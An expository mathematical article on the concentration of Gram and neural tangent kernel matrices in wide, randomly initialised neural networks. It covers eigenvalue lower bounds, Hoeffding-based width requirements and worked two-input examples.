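# Concentration of Gram matrices in randomly initialised neural networks

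## Random weights, Gram matrices and what concentration means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training algorithm tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. The algorithm needs starting values, which are usually drawn at random. An untrained network is therefore a random function, and anything calculated from it is random too, including the Gram matrix (or Gramian) of a set of inputs. This is a square table with one row and one column per input, and each entry measures how similarly the network processes a pair of inputs. Redrawing the weights changes the entries, but only slightly in a wide network, one with many units in each layer, because almost every draw gives a matrix close to the same fixed one, the mean matrix.

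A concentration result makes that fact quantitative. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the random matrix lies within a distance t of its mean, provided the width m exceeds an explicit function of t, δ and the number of inputs n. A limit theorem is weaker because it describes only what happens as m tends to infinity and does not establish whether a thousand units are enough.

Most of the interest in this concentration comes from the theory of training. Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent drives the training error of a sufficiently wide network to zero as long as no two inputs are parallel. Early in the proof, they show that the initial Gram matrix is close to its mean. Newer proofs still need this step. For example, *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed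 Neural Networks* (2026), on networks trained to satisfy differential equations, relies on a lower bound for the smallest eigenvalue of the initial Gram matrix.

### A network with one hidden layer

The effect already appears in a network with a single hidden layer:

f(x) = m^(-1/2) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the m terms is a neuron. Neuron r takes the inner product of x with its own weight vector w_r, applies a fixed activation function σ, and multiplies the result by an output weight a_r.

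Two activation functions recur in this literature. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is σ(z) = max(z, 0), so a neuron outputs 0 when w_r·x is negative and w_r·x when it is positive. Its slope σ' is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. The slope is undefined at zero, where Du and colleagues set it to 1. This choice has no effect at random initialisation, because w_r·x is zero with probability zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1.

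At initialisation, Du and colleagues independently draw every entry of every w_r from the standard Gaussian distribution and set each a_r to +1 or −1 with equal probability. They also scale every input to length 1. Then w_r·x is standard Gaussian for every input x, and w_r·x_i and w_r·x_j have correlation x_i·x_j for any two inputs x_i and x_j. The statistics of the network therefore depend on the inputs only through the angles between them.

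The factor m^(-1/2) keeps the output at a constant typical size as neurons are added, because a sum of m independent terms with mean zero grows like √m. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022) compares this convention with the one common in practice, which omits the factor and draws the output weights with variance 1/m instead. The two untrained networks have the same distribution of outputs, but in the common convention the Gram matrix of gradients grows in proportion to the width. It therefore has no fixed limit unless it is multiplied by a learning rate proportional to 1/m.

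### Two Gram matrices

The Gram matrix G of n vectors v_1, …, v_n, one for each input, has the inner product v_i·v_j in row i and column j. It is symmetric. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. G has no negative eigenvalues because, for any coefficients c, cᵀGc equals the squared length of Σ c_i v_i, which cannot be negative. G has a zero eigenvalue exactly when Σ c_i v_i = 0 for some coefficients that are not all zero, and it is then singular, meaning that it has no inverse.

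The *feature Gram matrix* uses the activations of the hidden layer as the vectors. Its entries are

G_ij = (1/m) Σ_r σ(w_r·x_i) σ(w_r·x_j).

Some authors call it the conjugate kernel matrix. The *tangent Gram matrix*, or neural tangent kernel (NTK) matrix, uses gradients. The vector for x_i lists how fast f(x_i) changes when each weight changes. The derivative with respect to a_r is m^(-1/2) σ(w_r·x_i), and the derivative with respect to w_r is m^(-1/2) a_r σ'(w_r·x_i) x_i. Multiplying out gives

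K_ij = (1/m) Σ_r [ σ(w_r·x_i) σ(w_r·x_j) + a_r² σ'(w_r·x_i) σ'(w_r·x_j) (x_i·x_j) ].

*A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019) defines the two halves of this sum as separate matrices, each with an extra factor 1/n, and adds them. The half without slopes is again the feature Gram matrix G, and it is the only part left when only the output weights train. When only the hidden weights train, the half with slopes is left. Du and colleagues mainly study this second case. With a_r = ±1, every a_r² equals 1, so the random signs have no effect on the matrix. With ReLU, the slopes are 0 or 1, and the entry becomes x_i·x_j times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs.

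Both formulas are averages over neurons. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write H(w) for the n × n matrix that a single neuron with weights w contributes. The whole Gram matrix is then the average of H(w_1), …, H(w_m), and the width m is the number of independent random matrices in that average. Since the neurons share one distribution, the expectation of the average equals the expectation of a single H(w). With one hidden layer, the mean matrix is therefore the same at every width, and the remaining question is how quickly the average approaches its mean as the width grows. Deeper networks lose this structure, because all neurons in a later layer receive the same random signals from the layer below.

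Concentration depends on the number of independent matrices, which can be smaller than the number of neurons. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) uses a popular initialisation that duplicates each hidden neuron and gives the two copies output weights +1 and −1, so that the untrained network outputs exactly zero. Both copies contribute the same matrix, so a network of m neurons averages only m/2 independent matrices.

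Some minimum width is necessary however the weights are drawn. A single neuron's contribution to the feature Gram matrix has rank one (all its rows are multiples of one row), so G is singular whenever m is less than n. Its contribution to the hidden-weight part of K has rank at most d, so that part is singular whenever md is less than n. The contributions also differ in how large they can be. For unit inputs and ReLU, one neuron's hidden-weight contribution stretches no vector by more than a factor of n. For tanh with both layers trained, Zhu's corresponding bound is 2n. The ReLU feature contribution has no such bound because a Gaussian weight vector can be arbitrarily long, so proofs about it need extra care with rare large neurons.

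### Measuring the deviation

M denotes the mean matrix, and Δ = K − M is the deviation. Concentration results commonly define the distance t in one of two ways.

The Frobenius norm of Δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is easy to bound because each entry is an average of ordinary random numbers, but Roch (2021) points out in *High-Dimensional Probability and Statistics* that it does not relate directly to what a matrix does to vectors. The operator norm does, because it is the largest factor by which Δ stretches any vector. For a symmetric matrix, this is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value.

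The operator norm is at most the Frobenius norm, which is at most √n times the operator norm. The two are equal when Δ has rank one, as Song and Yang note. They are furthest apart for a matrix like the identity, whose operator norm is 1 and whose Frobenius norm is √n. If every entry of Δ is at most ε in absolute value, the Frobenius norm is at most nε, and so is the operator norm. This is the simplest way to turn bounds on single entries into a bound on the whole matrix, but the result can be quite loose when n is large.

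The operator norm is the right distance for one purpose in particular, which is to protect the smallest eigenvalue. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of M. *Weyl's inequality*, in the case needed here, states that a deviation of operator norm at most t lowers the smallest eigenvalue by at most t:

λ_min(K) ≥ λ₀ − t.

The bound holds because the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix K is the minimum of vᵀKv over unit vectors v, and for each such v, vᵀKv = vᵀMv + vᵀΔv ≥ λ₀ − t. *Weyl's Inequality* (Shiozaki, 2026) gives the general version for all eigenvalues, including the fact that the smallest eigenvalue of a sum is at least the sum of the smallest eigenvalues.

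Whether a deviation matters therefore depends on its size relative to λ₀. An operator-norm error of 0.01 is harmless if λ₀ is 1/3 but leaves no guarantee if λ₀ is 0.001. Du and colleagues set the tolerance at t = λ₀/4, which keeps the smallest eigenvalue at or above 3λ₀/4. The 2026 proof for physics-informed networks establishes the same bound.

The smallest eigenvalue of K matters because it sets a minimum rate at which training reduces the error. Let r now stand for the residual, the vector of differences between the network's n outputs and the n training labels, and let the weights follow gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on half the squared length of r. The flow moves the weights along −Σ_j r_j ∇f(x_j), so the output on x_i changes at the rate −Σ_j r_j ∇f(x_i)·∇f(x_j). In matrix form this is r' = −K r. The squared length of r therefore changes at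 the rate −2rᵀKr, which is at most −2λ_min(K) times that squared length. As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above some λ > 0, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λs) with time s. If the smallest eigenvalue were zero and K stayed fixed, an error along the corresponding eigenvector would never shrink. K does change during training, so *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) separates the claim that K is nearly deterministic at the start from the claim that it is frozen during training. Concentration establishes only the first claim, so a full convergence proof also needs an argument about how the weights move.

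### Two inputs at 60 degrees

A small example can be worked by hand. Two inputs of length 1 are at an angle of 60 degrees, so x_1·x_2 = 1/2. The network uses ReLU, its output weights are ±1, and only the hidden weights are trained. A neuron is active on an input when its weight vector lies within 90 degrees of that input. In the plane spanned by the two inputs, the weight directions that make a neuron active on both fill a wedge of 180 − 60 = 120 degrees out of 360, so a random neuron is active on both with probability 1/3. The probabilities of the other cases follow by symmetry.

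| Neuron active on | Probability | Diagonal entries contributed | Off-diagonal entry contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| both inputs | 1/3 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 |
| x_1 only | 1/6 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| x_2 only | 1/6 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| neither | 1/3 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Averaging over the rows gives a mean matrix with 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it. This agrees with the general formula in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019), which gives the mean entry for two unit inputs x and x' as x·x'(π − arccos x·x')/(2π). The eigenvalues are 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, with eigenvector (1, 1), and 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, with eigenvector (1, −1), so λ₀ = 1/3. During training, an error shared by the two inputs decays at twice the rate of an error with opposite signs on them, so the network is slower to separate the two outputs than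 to shift them together.

With a single neuron, the Gram matrix is far from its mean. It is singular in three of the four cases, which together have probability 2/3. With m neurons, a diagonal entry is the fraction of neurons active on one input, which is an average of m fair coin flips and has standard deviation 0.5/√m. The off-diagonal entry is half the fraction active on both inputs, with standard deviation ½√(1/3 × 2/3)/√m, or about 0.24/√m. These standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.024 at m = 100, and 0.005 and 0.0024 at m = 10,000. A hundredfold increase in width therefore improves the accuracy only tenfold. Every result that follows from plain averaging has this 1/√m rate.

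In one possible draw with m = 100, 47 neurons are active on x_1, 46 on x_2 and 34 on both. The Gram matrix then has diagonal entries 0.47 and 0.46 and off-diagonal entries 0.17, and its smallest eigenvalue is 0.295. Its deviation from the mean has operator norm 0.041, so Weyl's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.292 on that eigenvalue, which is nearly exact. The deviation's Frobenius norm is 0.050, which gives a lower bound of only 0.283, but the difference between the norms hardly matters with two inputs.

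The distribution of the random output weights affects how tightly the Gram matrix concentrates around its mean. If the a_r are standard Gaussian instead of coin flips, as in the survey by Golikov and colleagues, the mean matrix is unchanged, because a_r² still averages to 1. But a_r² now varies from neuron to neuron, which raises the standard deviations to about 1.12/√m on the diagonal and 0.47/√m off it. The network therefore needs four to five times the width for the same accuracy.

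The feature Gram matrix of the same two inputs has a different mean. The formula that Cho and Saul derived in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009) gives entries of 1/2 on the diagonal and about 0.30 off it, so the eigenvalues are roughly 0.80 and 0.20. The ReLU features are more alike than the inputs (a cosine of 0.61, against 0.5), while the gradients with respect to the hidden weights are less alike (a cosine of 1/3). If both layers train, the two mean matrices add, and the smallest eigenvalue rises to about 0.53.

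Standard deviations describe only typical draws, so a guarantee with failure probability δ requires tail bounds. It has to cover atypical draws too, and for n inputs it has to hold for all n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries at once.

### Origins

The mean matrix arose in Bayesian statistics before it was used to study training. In *Priors for Infinite Networks*, Neal (1996) used random weights to express beliefs about an unknown function before seeing any data. Neal showed that with Gaussian output weights, the random function tends to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. With suitable scaling, networks therefore did not need to be kept small to avoid overfitting. The covariance of the limiting process is the mean feature Gram matrix, up to scaling and a bias term.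 Neal showed that the limit exists but did not give this covariance. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, derived it as an expectation over a single hidden unit, with closed formulas for sigmoidal and Gaussian units. Williams expected finite networks to approach the limit at a rate of one over the square root of the number of units. In small experiments with one-dimensional inputs, a finite network usually needed hundreds of units to predict about as well as the infinite one, though sometimes ten were enough.

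In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht started from a kernel, a function that assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs, and approximated it with the same kind of average. They wanted to avoid computing the full matrix of similarities, since training on half a million examples could take days. They replaced the kernel with inner products of D random features, which in one version were sines and cosines of random projections of the input. Each inner product is a sample average whose expectation is the kernel, and for a fixed pair of inputs the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2exp(−Dε²/2). This is a concentration bound for one entry of a Gram matrix, with explicit constants. A hidden layer with frozen random weights is a random-feature map in the same sense.

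Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, shifted the focus from activations to gradients. They began with a random-feature model, then proved that for networks of any fixed depth, the tangent kernel, which is random at initialisation, converges in probability to a deterministic limit as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. They also proved that for smooth activations it stays at that limit during training. They did not give a rate of convergence. In the same year, Du and colleagues gave one for the ReLU network with one hidden layer of width m, showing that the operator-norm gap between the tangent Gram matrix and its mean at initialisation is of order 1/√m.

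## How far the mean matrix is from singular

A Gram matrix K close to its mean M is useful for training only if the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of M is positive. If λ₀ = 0, Weyl's inequality gives no positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of K, and with one hidden layer, increasing the width does not help. In that case some unit vector v satisfies vᵀMv = 0, and vᵀMv is the average of vᵀH(w)v over random neurons. Since vᵀH(w)v is never negative and has mean zero, it equals zero with probability one. Every neuron therefore contributes zero to vᵀKv, so K is singular at every width.

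Whether λ₀ is positive depends on the inputs, the activation and the distribution of the weights. Zhu gives an example in which the weights make λ₀ zero. If every hidden weight and bias of a tanh network starts at zero, each neuron outputs 0 with slope 1, and the mean matrix is the input Gram matrix, whose entries are the inner products x_i·x_j. Its rank is at most the input dimension d, so it is singular whenever there are more than d inputs.

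### Why half of λ₀

Convergence proofs usually allow the smallest eigenvalue to fall from λ₀ to λ₀/2. Du and colleagues allow λ₀/4 for the random deviation and another λ₀/4 for the change in the matrix during training. With the remaining λ₀/2, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀s) with time s. Zhu allows a deviation of λ₀/4 in each half of the tangent Gram matrix. This uses up λ₀/2 before training starts and lowers the guaranteed rate to e^(−λ₀s/2). Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2021), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, also allow λ₀/2 at initialisation, so the smallest eigenvalue of the random matrix lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times its limit.

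The factor of one half in the tolerance λ₀/2 is chosen for convenience. When the deviation shrinks like 1/√m, keeping it below cλ₀ requires a width m proportional to 1/(cλ₀)². Reducing c from 1/2 to 1/4 quadruples the required width but raises the guaranteed smallest eigenvalue only from λ₀/2 to 3λ₀/4. The choice of c changes the required width only by a constant factor, whereas λ₀ can vary by many orders of magnitude between data sets.

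### Why λ₀ is positive for ReLU

Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ > 0 for a ReLU network with trained hidden weights if no two inputs are parallel. They treat each input x_i as a function of the weight vector w:

φ_i(w) = x_i if w·x_i ≥ 0, and φ_i(w) = 0 otherwise.

Up to the factor a_r/√m, φ_i(w) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights of one neuron. The mean matrix has entries M_ij = E[φ_i(w)·φ_j(w)], so it is the Gram matrix of the functions φ_i. It is therefore singular exactly when some combination Σ c_i φ_i, with the c_i not all zero, vanishes for almost every w. The proof rules this out in three steps.

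1. The function φ_i jumps only on the hyperplane D_i, which consists of all w with w·x_i = 0. If x_i and x_j are not parallel, D_i and D_j are different hyperplanes, and their intersection has one dimension fewer than D_i. Finitely many such intersections cannot cover D_i, so D_i contains a point z that lies on no other hyperplane.
2. A small enough ball around z stays clear of all the other hyperplanes. Inside it, every φ_j with j ≠ i is constant, while φ_i equals x_i on one side of D_i and 0 on the other.
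3. Crossing D_i inside the ball therefore changes Σ c_j φ_j by exactly c_i x_i. If the sum vanishes almost everywhere on both sides, then c_i x_i = 0, and hence c_i = 0. The same argument works for every i.

The condition is slightly stronger than necessary. Two opposite inputs x and −x are parallel, but no neuron is active on both, so their mean matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and 0 off it, which gives λ₀ = 1/2. Opposite pairs can make the matrix singular only when there are several of them. More than d pairs always do, since φ_x − φ_(−x) equals the constant vector x for almost every w, and more than d vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent. Two equal inputs always make the matrix singular because they produce two equal rows.

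### Other activations and the role of biases

Smooth activations such as tanh need a different argument because their slope has no jump. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2019) assume that the activation is analytic (a convergent power series represents it near every point) and not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because they offer too few independent functions. With σ(z) = z², for instance, the hidden-weight part of the mean matrix has entries 4(x_i·x_j)². Its rank is at most d(d + 1)/2, so it is singular whenever there are more than d(d + 1)/2 inputs, however well they are spread out.

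Biases relax the condition on the inputs. A neuron with bias b computes σ(w·x + b), and w·x + b is the inner product of (w, b) and (x, 1). The vectors (x, 1) and (x', 1) are parallel only if x = x', because their last coordinates are equal. Jentzen and Kröger (2026), in *Convergence rates for gradient descent*, use this to replace "no two inputs are parallel" with "no two inputs are equal". Their argument allows any continuous activation made of finitely many straight pieces, at least two of which have different slopes. Each kink κ of the activation gives each input its own hyperplane, where (w, b)·(x_i, 1) = κ. Jentzen and Kröger show that every such hyperplane contains a point with a small ball around it that no other such hyperplane intersects. Crossing the hyperplane there changes the sum by c_i times the difference in slope times (x_i, 1), so c_i must again be zero.

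This argument also works when the biases are random, for example Gaussian, because (w, b) can then fall on both sides of every hyperplane. Jentzen and Kröger's theorem starts all biases at zero, and distinct inputs then do not always make the mean matrix nonsingular. For example, with ReLU and the inputs x, 2x and 3x, each neuron is active on all three inputs or on none, so the mean matrix has entries (1 + x_i·x_j)/2. Its rank is two, and (1, −2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. For ReLU and distinct inputs of length 1, the mean matrix is nonsingular even with zero initial biases. The only parallel inputs are then opposite pairs x and −x, with coefficients c and c', and crossing their shared hyperplane changes the sum by ((c + c')x, c − c'), which is zero only if both coefficients are zero.

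Neither of the two remaining conditions can simply be dropped. Jentzen and Kröger point out that an affine activation makes the whole network affine, so it cannot fit labels that are not an affine function of the inputs. If two equal inputs have different labels y and y', no network can bring the mean squared error below (y − y')²/(2n).

### What happens as two inputs approach each other

For the two unit inputs of the running example, now at a general angle θ of at most 90 degrees, the closed formulas give the exact value of λ₀ rather than only showing that it is positive. The smallest eigenvalue always belongs to the eigenvector (1, −1), so the smallest eigenvalues for the two layers add.

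| Angle between the inputs | λ₀, hidden weights trained | λ₀, output weights trained | λ₀, both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.841 |
| 60° | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.529 |
| 30° | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.199 |
| 10° | 0.0350 | 0.0073 | 0.0423 |
| 1° | 0.00285 | 0.000076 | 0.00293 |

For small θ in radians, the hidden-weight value is close to θ/(2π) and the output-weight value is close to θ²/4. The difference comes from the jump in the slope of ReLU. Two nearby inputs have almost identical gradients at most neurons, but a fraction θ/π of the neurons are active for only one of the inputs, and the gradients there differ completely. The activations are continuous, so they differ only by order θ, and the output-weight value depends on the square of that difference.

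When the two inputs are 1 degree apart, one neuron in 180 separates them on average. If a network has no such neuron and only the hidden weights are trained, the smallest eigenvalue of its Gram matrix is at most 0.00015, about a twentieth of λ₀.

Adding inputs cannot raise λ₀, because the minimum of vᵀMv over unit vectors includes vectors that involve only two inputs, so the closest pair sets an upper bound for the whole data set. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) derives its upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue from the 2 × 2 block of the closest pair, and adds a lower bound that also depends on the separation of the data. For fully connected networks of any depth and infinite width, *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) shows that a pair at a small angle θ forces an eigenvalue of order at most θ. It also reports that such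 pairs are common in large real data sets. Real inputs are seldom exactly parallel, as Du and colleagues say, but this guarantees only that λ₀ is positive, and it may still be far too small to give a useful width.

A small λ₀ may matter less for training than the worst-case rate suggests. For a close pair of inputs, the slowest direction to learn is the difference between the two outputs, but nearby inputs often have similar labels. If labels change by at most ℓ times the distance between inputs, *Label-NTK Alignments* bounds the squared component of the two labels along that direction by ℓ²(1 − cos θ). At 1 degree this is 0.00015ℓ², so the network has very little to learn in that direction.

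### A lower bound from Hermite polynomials

A lower bound has to account for all n inputs at once. One method expands the activation in Hermite polynomials h_0, h_1, h_2, …, which begin with 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. They are orthonormal for a standard Gaussian z: the mean of h_r(z)h_s(z) is 1 if r = s and 0 otherwise. Let μ_r be the coefficient of h_r in σ. For unit inputs, the mean of h_r(w·x_i)h_s(w·x_j) is (x_i·x_j)^r if r = s and 0 otherwise, so the mean feature Gram matrix has entries

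E[σ(w·x_i)σ(w·x_j)] = Σ_r μ_r² (x_i·x_j)^r.

The mean matrix is therefore a weighted sum of entrywise powers of the input Gram matrix. By Schur's product theorem, none of these powers has a negative eigenvalue, so for every r, the smallest eigenvalue of the sum is at least μ_r² times that of the r-th power.

High powers are easy to handle. Their diagonal entries remain 1, while the off-diagonal entries shrink towards zero as long as no two inputs are parallel. Gershgorin's theorem states that every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix lies within some row's sum of absolute off-diagonal entries from that row's diagonal entry. If no |x_i·x_j| exceeds ρ, it follows that

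λ₀ ≥ μ_r² (1 − (n − 1)ρ^r).

A larger r increases the bracketed factor but reduces the weight in front of it. For ReLU, μ_r² is about 0.080, 0.0066, 0.0020 and 0.0009 at r = 2, 4, 6 and 8. With 1,000 inputs whose pairwise cosines stay below 0.3 in absolute value, the bound gives no information at r = 2 or r = 4, and its best value is about 0.0008, at r = 8.

For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the contributions add up exactly. They are 0.125 from r = 1, 0.060 from r = 2, 0.006 from r = 4 and smaller amounts from higher even powers, for a total of 0.196. Using only r = 2 would discard the other contributions and guarantee just 0.060.

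Nguyen and colleagues apply this method to the infinite-width tangent Gram matrix of ReLU networks of any depth L. That matrix is a sum over layers. Each term is a mean feature matrix multiplied entry by entry by matrices of slope averages, whose diagonal entries are all 1 in the paper's normalisation. By another inequality of Schur, the smallest eigenvalue of such a product is at least the smallest eigenvalue of one factor times the smallest diagonal entry of the other, so λ₀ is at least the sum of the smallest eigenvalues of the feature matrices. The Hermite expansion then relates each feature matrix to powers of the one below it, until only powers of the input Gram matrix remain. Late layers may add little, since the mean feature matrix approaches rank one with depth, but adding layers does not reduce the contribution of the early ones.

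To control those powers, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent random vectors with mean zero and typical length √d. They also assume that any function of an input with bounded slope has Gaussian-type tails. Standard Gaussian inputs and inputs uniform on a sphere satisfy this. Such inputs are nearly orthogonal in high dimension, with cosines of order 1/√d. The theorem states that, for any fixed even r ≥ 2, λ₀ lies between a constant times μ_r²d and a constant times Ld, with probability at least

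1 − n e^(−cd) − n² exp(−c d n^(−2/(r − 0.5)))

for some constant c > 0. The factor d only reflects the squared length of the inputs, so for inputs of length 1 the lower bound does not shrink as n and d grow together. If n grows like d³, the last term vanishes only when r exceeds 6.5, which means r = 8 and a factor μ_r² of about 0.0009. In 50 random trials for each setting of a three-layer network, Nguyen and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue grew linearly with d, as the theorem predicts. They also extend the lower bound to finite networks with a single wide layer.

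### A lower bound from the separation of the inputs

The Hermite bound is uninformative when the dimension is fixed and the number of inputs keeps growing, because the inputs are then no longer nearly orthogonal. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, remove the assumption that the data are random. They consider any unit inputs in dimension d ≥ 3 and measure their separation q, the smallest value of |x_i − x_j| or |x_i + x_j| over all pairs. Let q' be the smallest |x_i − x_j| alone. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and both layers trained, they prove that with high probability

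d^(−3) q² ≲ λ_min(K) ≲ q',

where the symbol ≲ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The width has to be at least of order d³/q² times the largest eigenvalue of the input Gram matrix, again up to logarithms.

To prove the lower bound, Karhadkar and colleagues first study the infinite-width matrix. They place a weight c_i at each input x_i on the sphere and assign to every direction u the total weight in the hemisphere centred on u. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of slope averages is the minimum, over unit vectors c, of the mean square of this total. They expand the total in spherical harmonics, which are the counterpart on a sphere of sines and cosines on a circle. Taking the total over hemispheres multiplies each harmonic by a known factor that shrinks as the degree rises. If the inputs are close together, only high-degree harmonics can separate them, so the bound depends on small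 factors. The Hermite method has the same trade-off, because its higher-degree terms separate inputs better but have smaller coefficients.

In the two-input example, λ₀ is proportional to the distance between the inputs when the hidden weights are trained, and to the square of that distance when only the output weights are trained. The lower bounds of Karhadkar and colleagues are loose here because they are of order q² and q⁴ respectively, the squares of the true rates. Their upper bound, of order q', has the correct rate for a single close pair.

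For n inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, the bounds place the smallest eigenvalue between n^(−4/(d − 1)) and n^(−2/(d − 1)), up to constants and logarithms. With a million inputs in dimension 3, these expressions are 10^(−12) and 10^(−6). In dimension 101, they are about 0.58 and 0.76. Karhadkar and colleagues conclude that a dimension of order log n is necessary and sufficient to keep the smallest eigenvalue from shrinking with n, apart from logarithmic factors.

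In a fixed dimension, adding data must eventually bring some inputs close together, and λ₀ then tends to zero, so a positive λ₀ for each data set does not give one positive lower bound for all of them. For this reason, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) study the size of the data set, the separation between inputs and the smallest eigenvalue jointly in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*.

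The separation bound also applies to networks with biases. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) appends a 1 to each input, rescales the result to length 1 and averages over weight vectors drawn uniformly from the sphere in d + 1 dimensions. The bias is then random too, and the inputs x, 2x and 3x point in different directions, with a positive separation.

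### Numerical values for tanh

Bounds with unspecified constants do not give the size of λ₀ in a given case. Zhu computed it by numerical integration for a tanh network with both layers trained, Gaussian hidden weights, zero biases and inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere. λ₀ ranged from 0.048 to 0.066 over ten draws of 16 inputs in dimension 8, and from 0.054 to 0.086 over ten draws of 32 inputs in dimension 16. Doubling both the number of inputs and the dimension raised the range slightly because the extra dimensions spread the inputs out more than the extra inputs crowded them.

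These values are small compared with the average eigenvalue of the same matrices, which is about 0.86. In the Hermite expansion, the linear term of the mean matrix is about 0.73 times the input Gram matrix. With twice as many inputs as dimensions, the input Gram matrix is singular, and the linear term contributes nothing in at least half of the n directions. Only the cubic and higher terms contribute in those directions, and each diagonal entry of their sum is about 0.125. λ₀ is therefore small because it depends on the nonlinear part of the tanh network, which is small at initialisation. With a tolerance of λ₀/2, the random matrix may deviate from its mean by only 0.024 to 0.043 in operator norm in these examples.

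## Bounding the matrix entry by entry

The simplest way to keep a random Gram matrix close to its mean is to control each entry separately and then combine the errors. Du and colleagues prove their initialisation lemma this way. For their ReLU network with only the hidden weights trained, K lies within λ₀/4 of its mean M in operator norm with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the width m is at least a constant times

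n² λ₀^(−2) log(n/δ).

### A single entry

For a fixed pair of inputs, K_ij is an average of m independent terms. The term for neuron r equals x_i·x_j if the neuron is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise, so it always lies in an interval of length |x_i·x_j|, which is at most 1. *Hoeffding's inequality* applies to any such average. If Z_1, …, Z_m are independent and each lies in an interval of length R, their average Z̄ satisfies

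P(|Z̄ − E Z̄| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/R²).

The proof starts from *Markov's inequality*: a random variable that is never negative reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Let S be the sum of the centred terms Z_r − E Z_r. Applying Markov's inequality to exp(sS), for any s > 0, gives

P(S ≥ mε) ≤ exp(−smε) E exp(sS).

Because the terms are independent, the mean on the right is a product of m means, one per neuron. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by exp(s²R²/8). The total exponent is then at most m(s²R²/8 − sε). This bound is smallest at s = 4ε/R², where it equals −2mε²/R². The same argument applied to −S bounds deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

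The probability falls exponentially with the width because independence lets the mean of exp(sS) split into a product. Without independence, the bound would not follow.

### All the entries together

A symmetric n × n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, and the guarantee has to cover all of them in the same draw of the weights. The *union bound* states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. It needs no independence between the events. This matters here because all the entries depend on the same neurons. With R = 1, the probability that some entry deviates by ε or more is therefore at most

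n(n + 1) exp(−2mε²).

Through the Frobenius norm, errors of at most ε in every entry keep the operator norm of K − M at or below nε. A tolerance of λ₀/2 for the whole matrix therefore allows ε = λ₀/(2n) for each entry. Substituting this value and solving for the width gives

m ≥ 2n² λ₀^(−2) log(n(n + 1)/δ),

where log is the natural logarithm. With the tolerance λ₀/4 of Du and colleagues, the factor 2 becomes 8.

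Doubling n or halving λ₀ roughly quadruples the required width. When the input dimension is fixed, λ₀ also shrinks as inputs are added, so the required width grows faster than n². The failure probability appears only inside a logarithm, so making it much smaller requires little extra width.

The same calculation works for other bounded terms. In a tanh network with both layers trained and output weights ±1, the product of two activations lies in an interval of length 2, and the product of two slopes times x_i·x_j lies in an interval of length at most 1. R is therefore at most 3, and the sufficient width is at most nine times as large for the same λ₀.

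### The number of neurons in the example

For the two inputs at 60 degrees, n = 2 and λ₀ = 1/3. Keeping the smallest eigenvalue at or above λ₀/2 = 1/6 allows each entry an error of 1/12. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives

m ≥ 2 × 4 × 9 × log(600) ≈ 460.6,

so 461 neurons suffice.

Hoeffding's inequality is fairly accurate for these entries. A diagonal entry has standard deviation 0.5/√461, or about 0.023, so an error of 1/12 is 3.6 standard deviations. By the normal approximation, the probability of such an error in either diagonal entry is about 0.0007, and about 280 neurons would be enough for a probability of 0.01.

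Published constants are usually much larger because they serve only to establish the order of the width. The proof by Du and colleagues bounds every entry's error by 4√(log(n/δ)/m), which in this example leads to about 48,800 neurons for a tolerance of λ₀/4. The sharper constants above give 1,843 for the same tolerance. (The printed proof also sets the failure probability of a single entry to n²δ, where the union bound requires δ/n².)

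### Entries without a bound

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply if the output weights are Gaussian, because each term then contains a factor a_r², which can be arbitrarily large. The proof uses the mean of exp(sa²) and may need any value of s, but for a standard Gaussian a, this mean is (1 − 2s)^(−1/2) when s < 1/2 and infinite when s ≥ 1/2.

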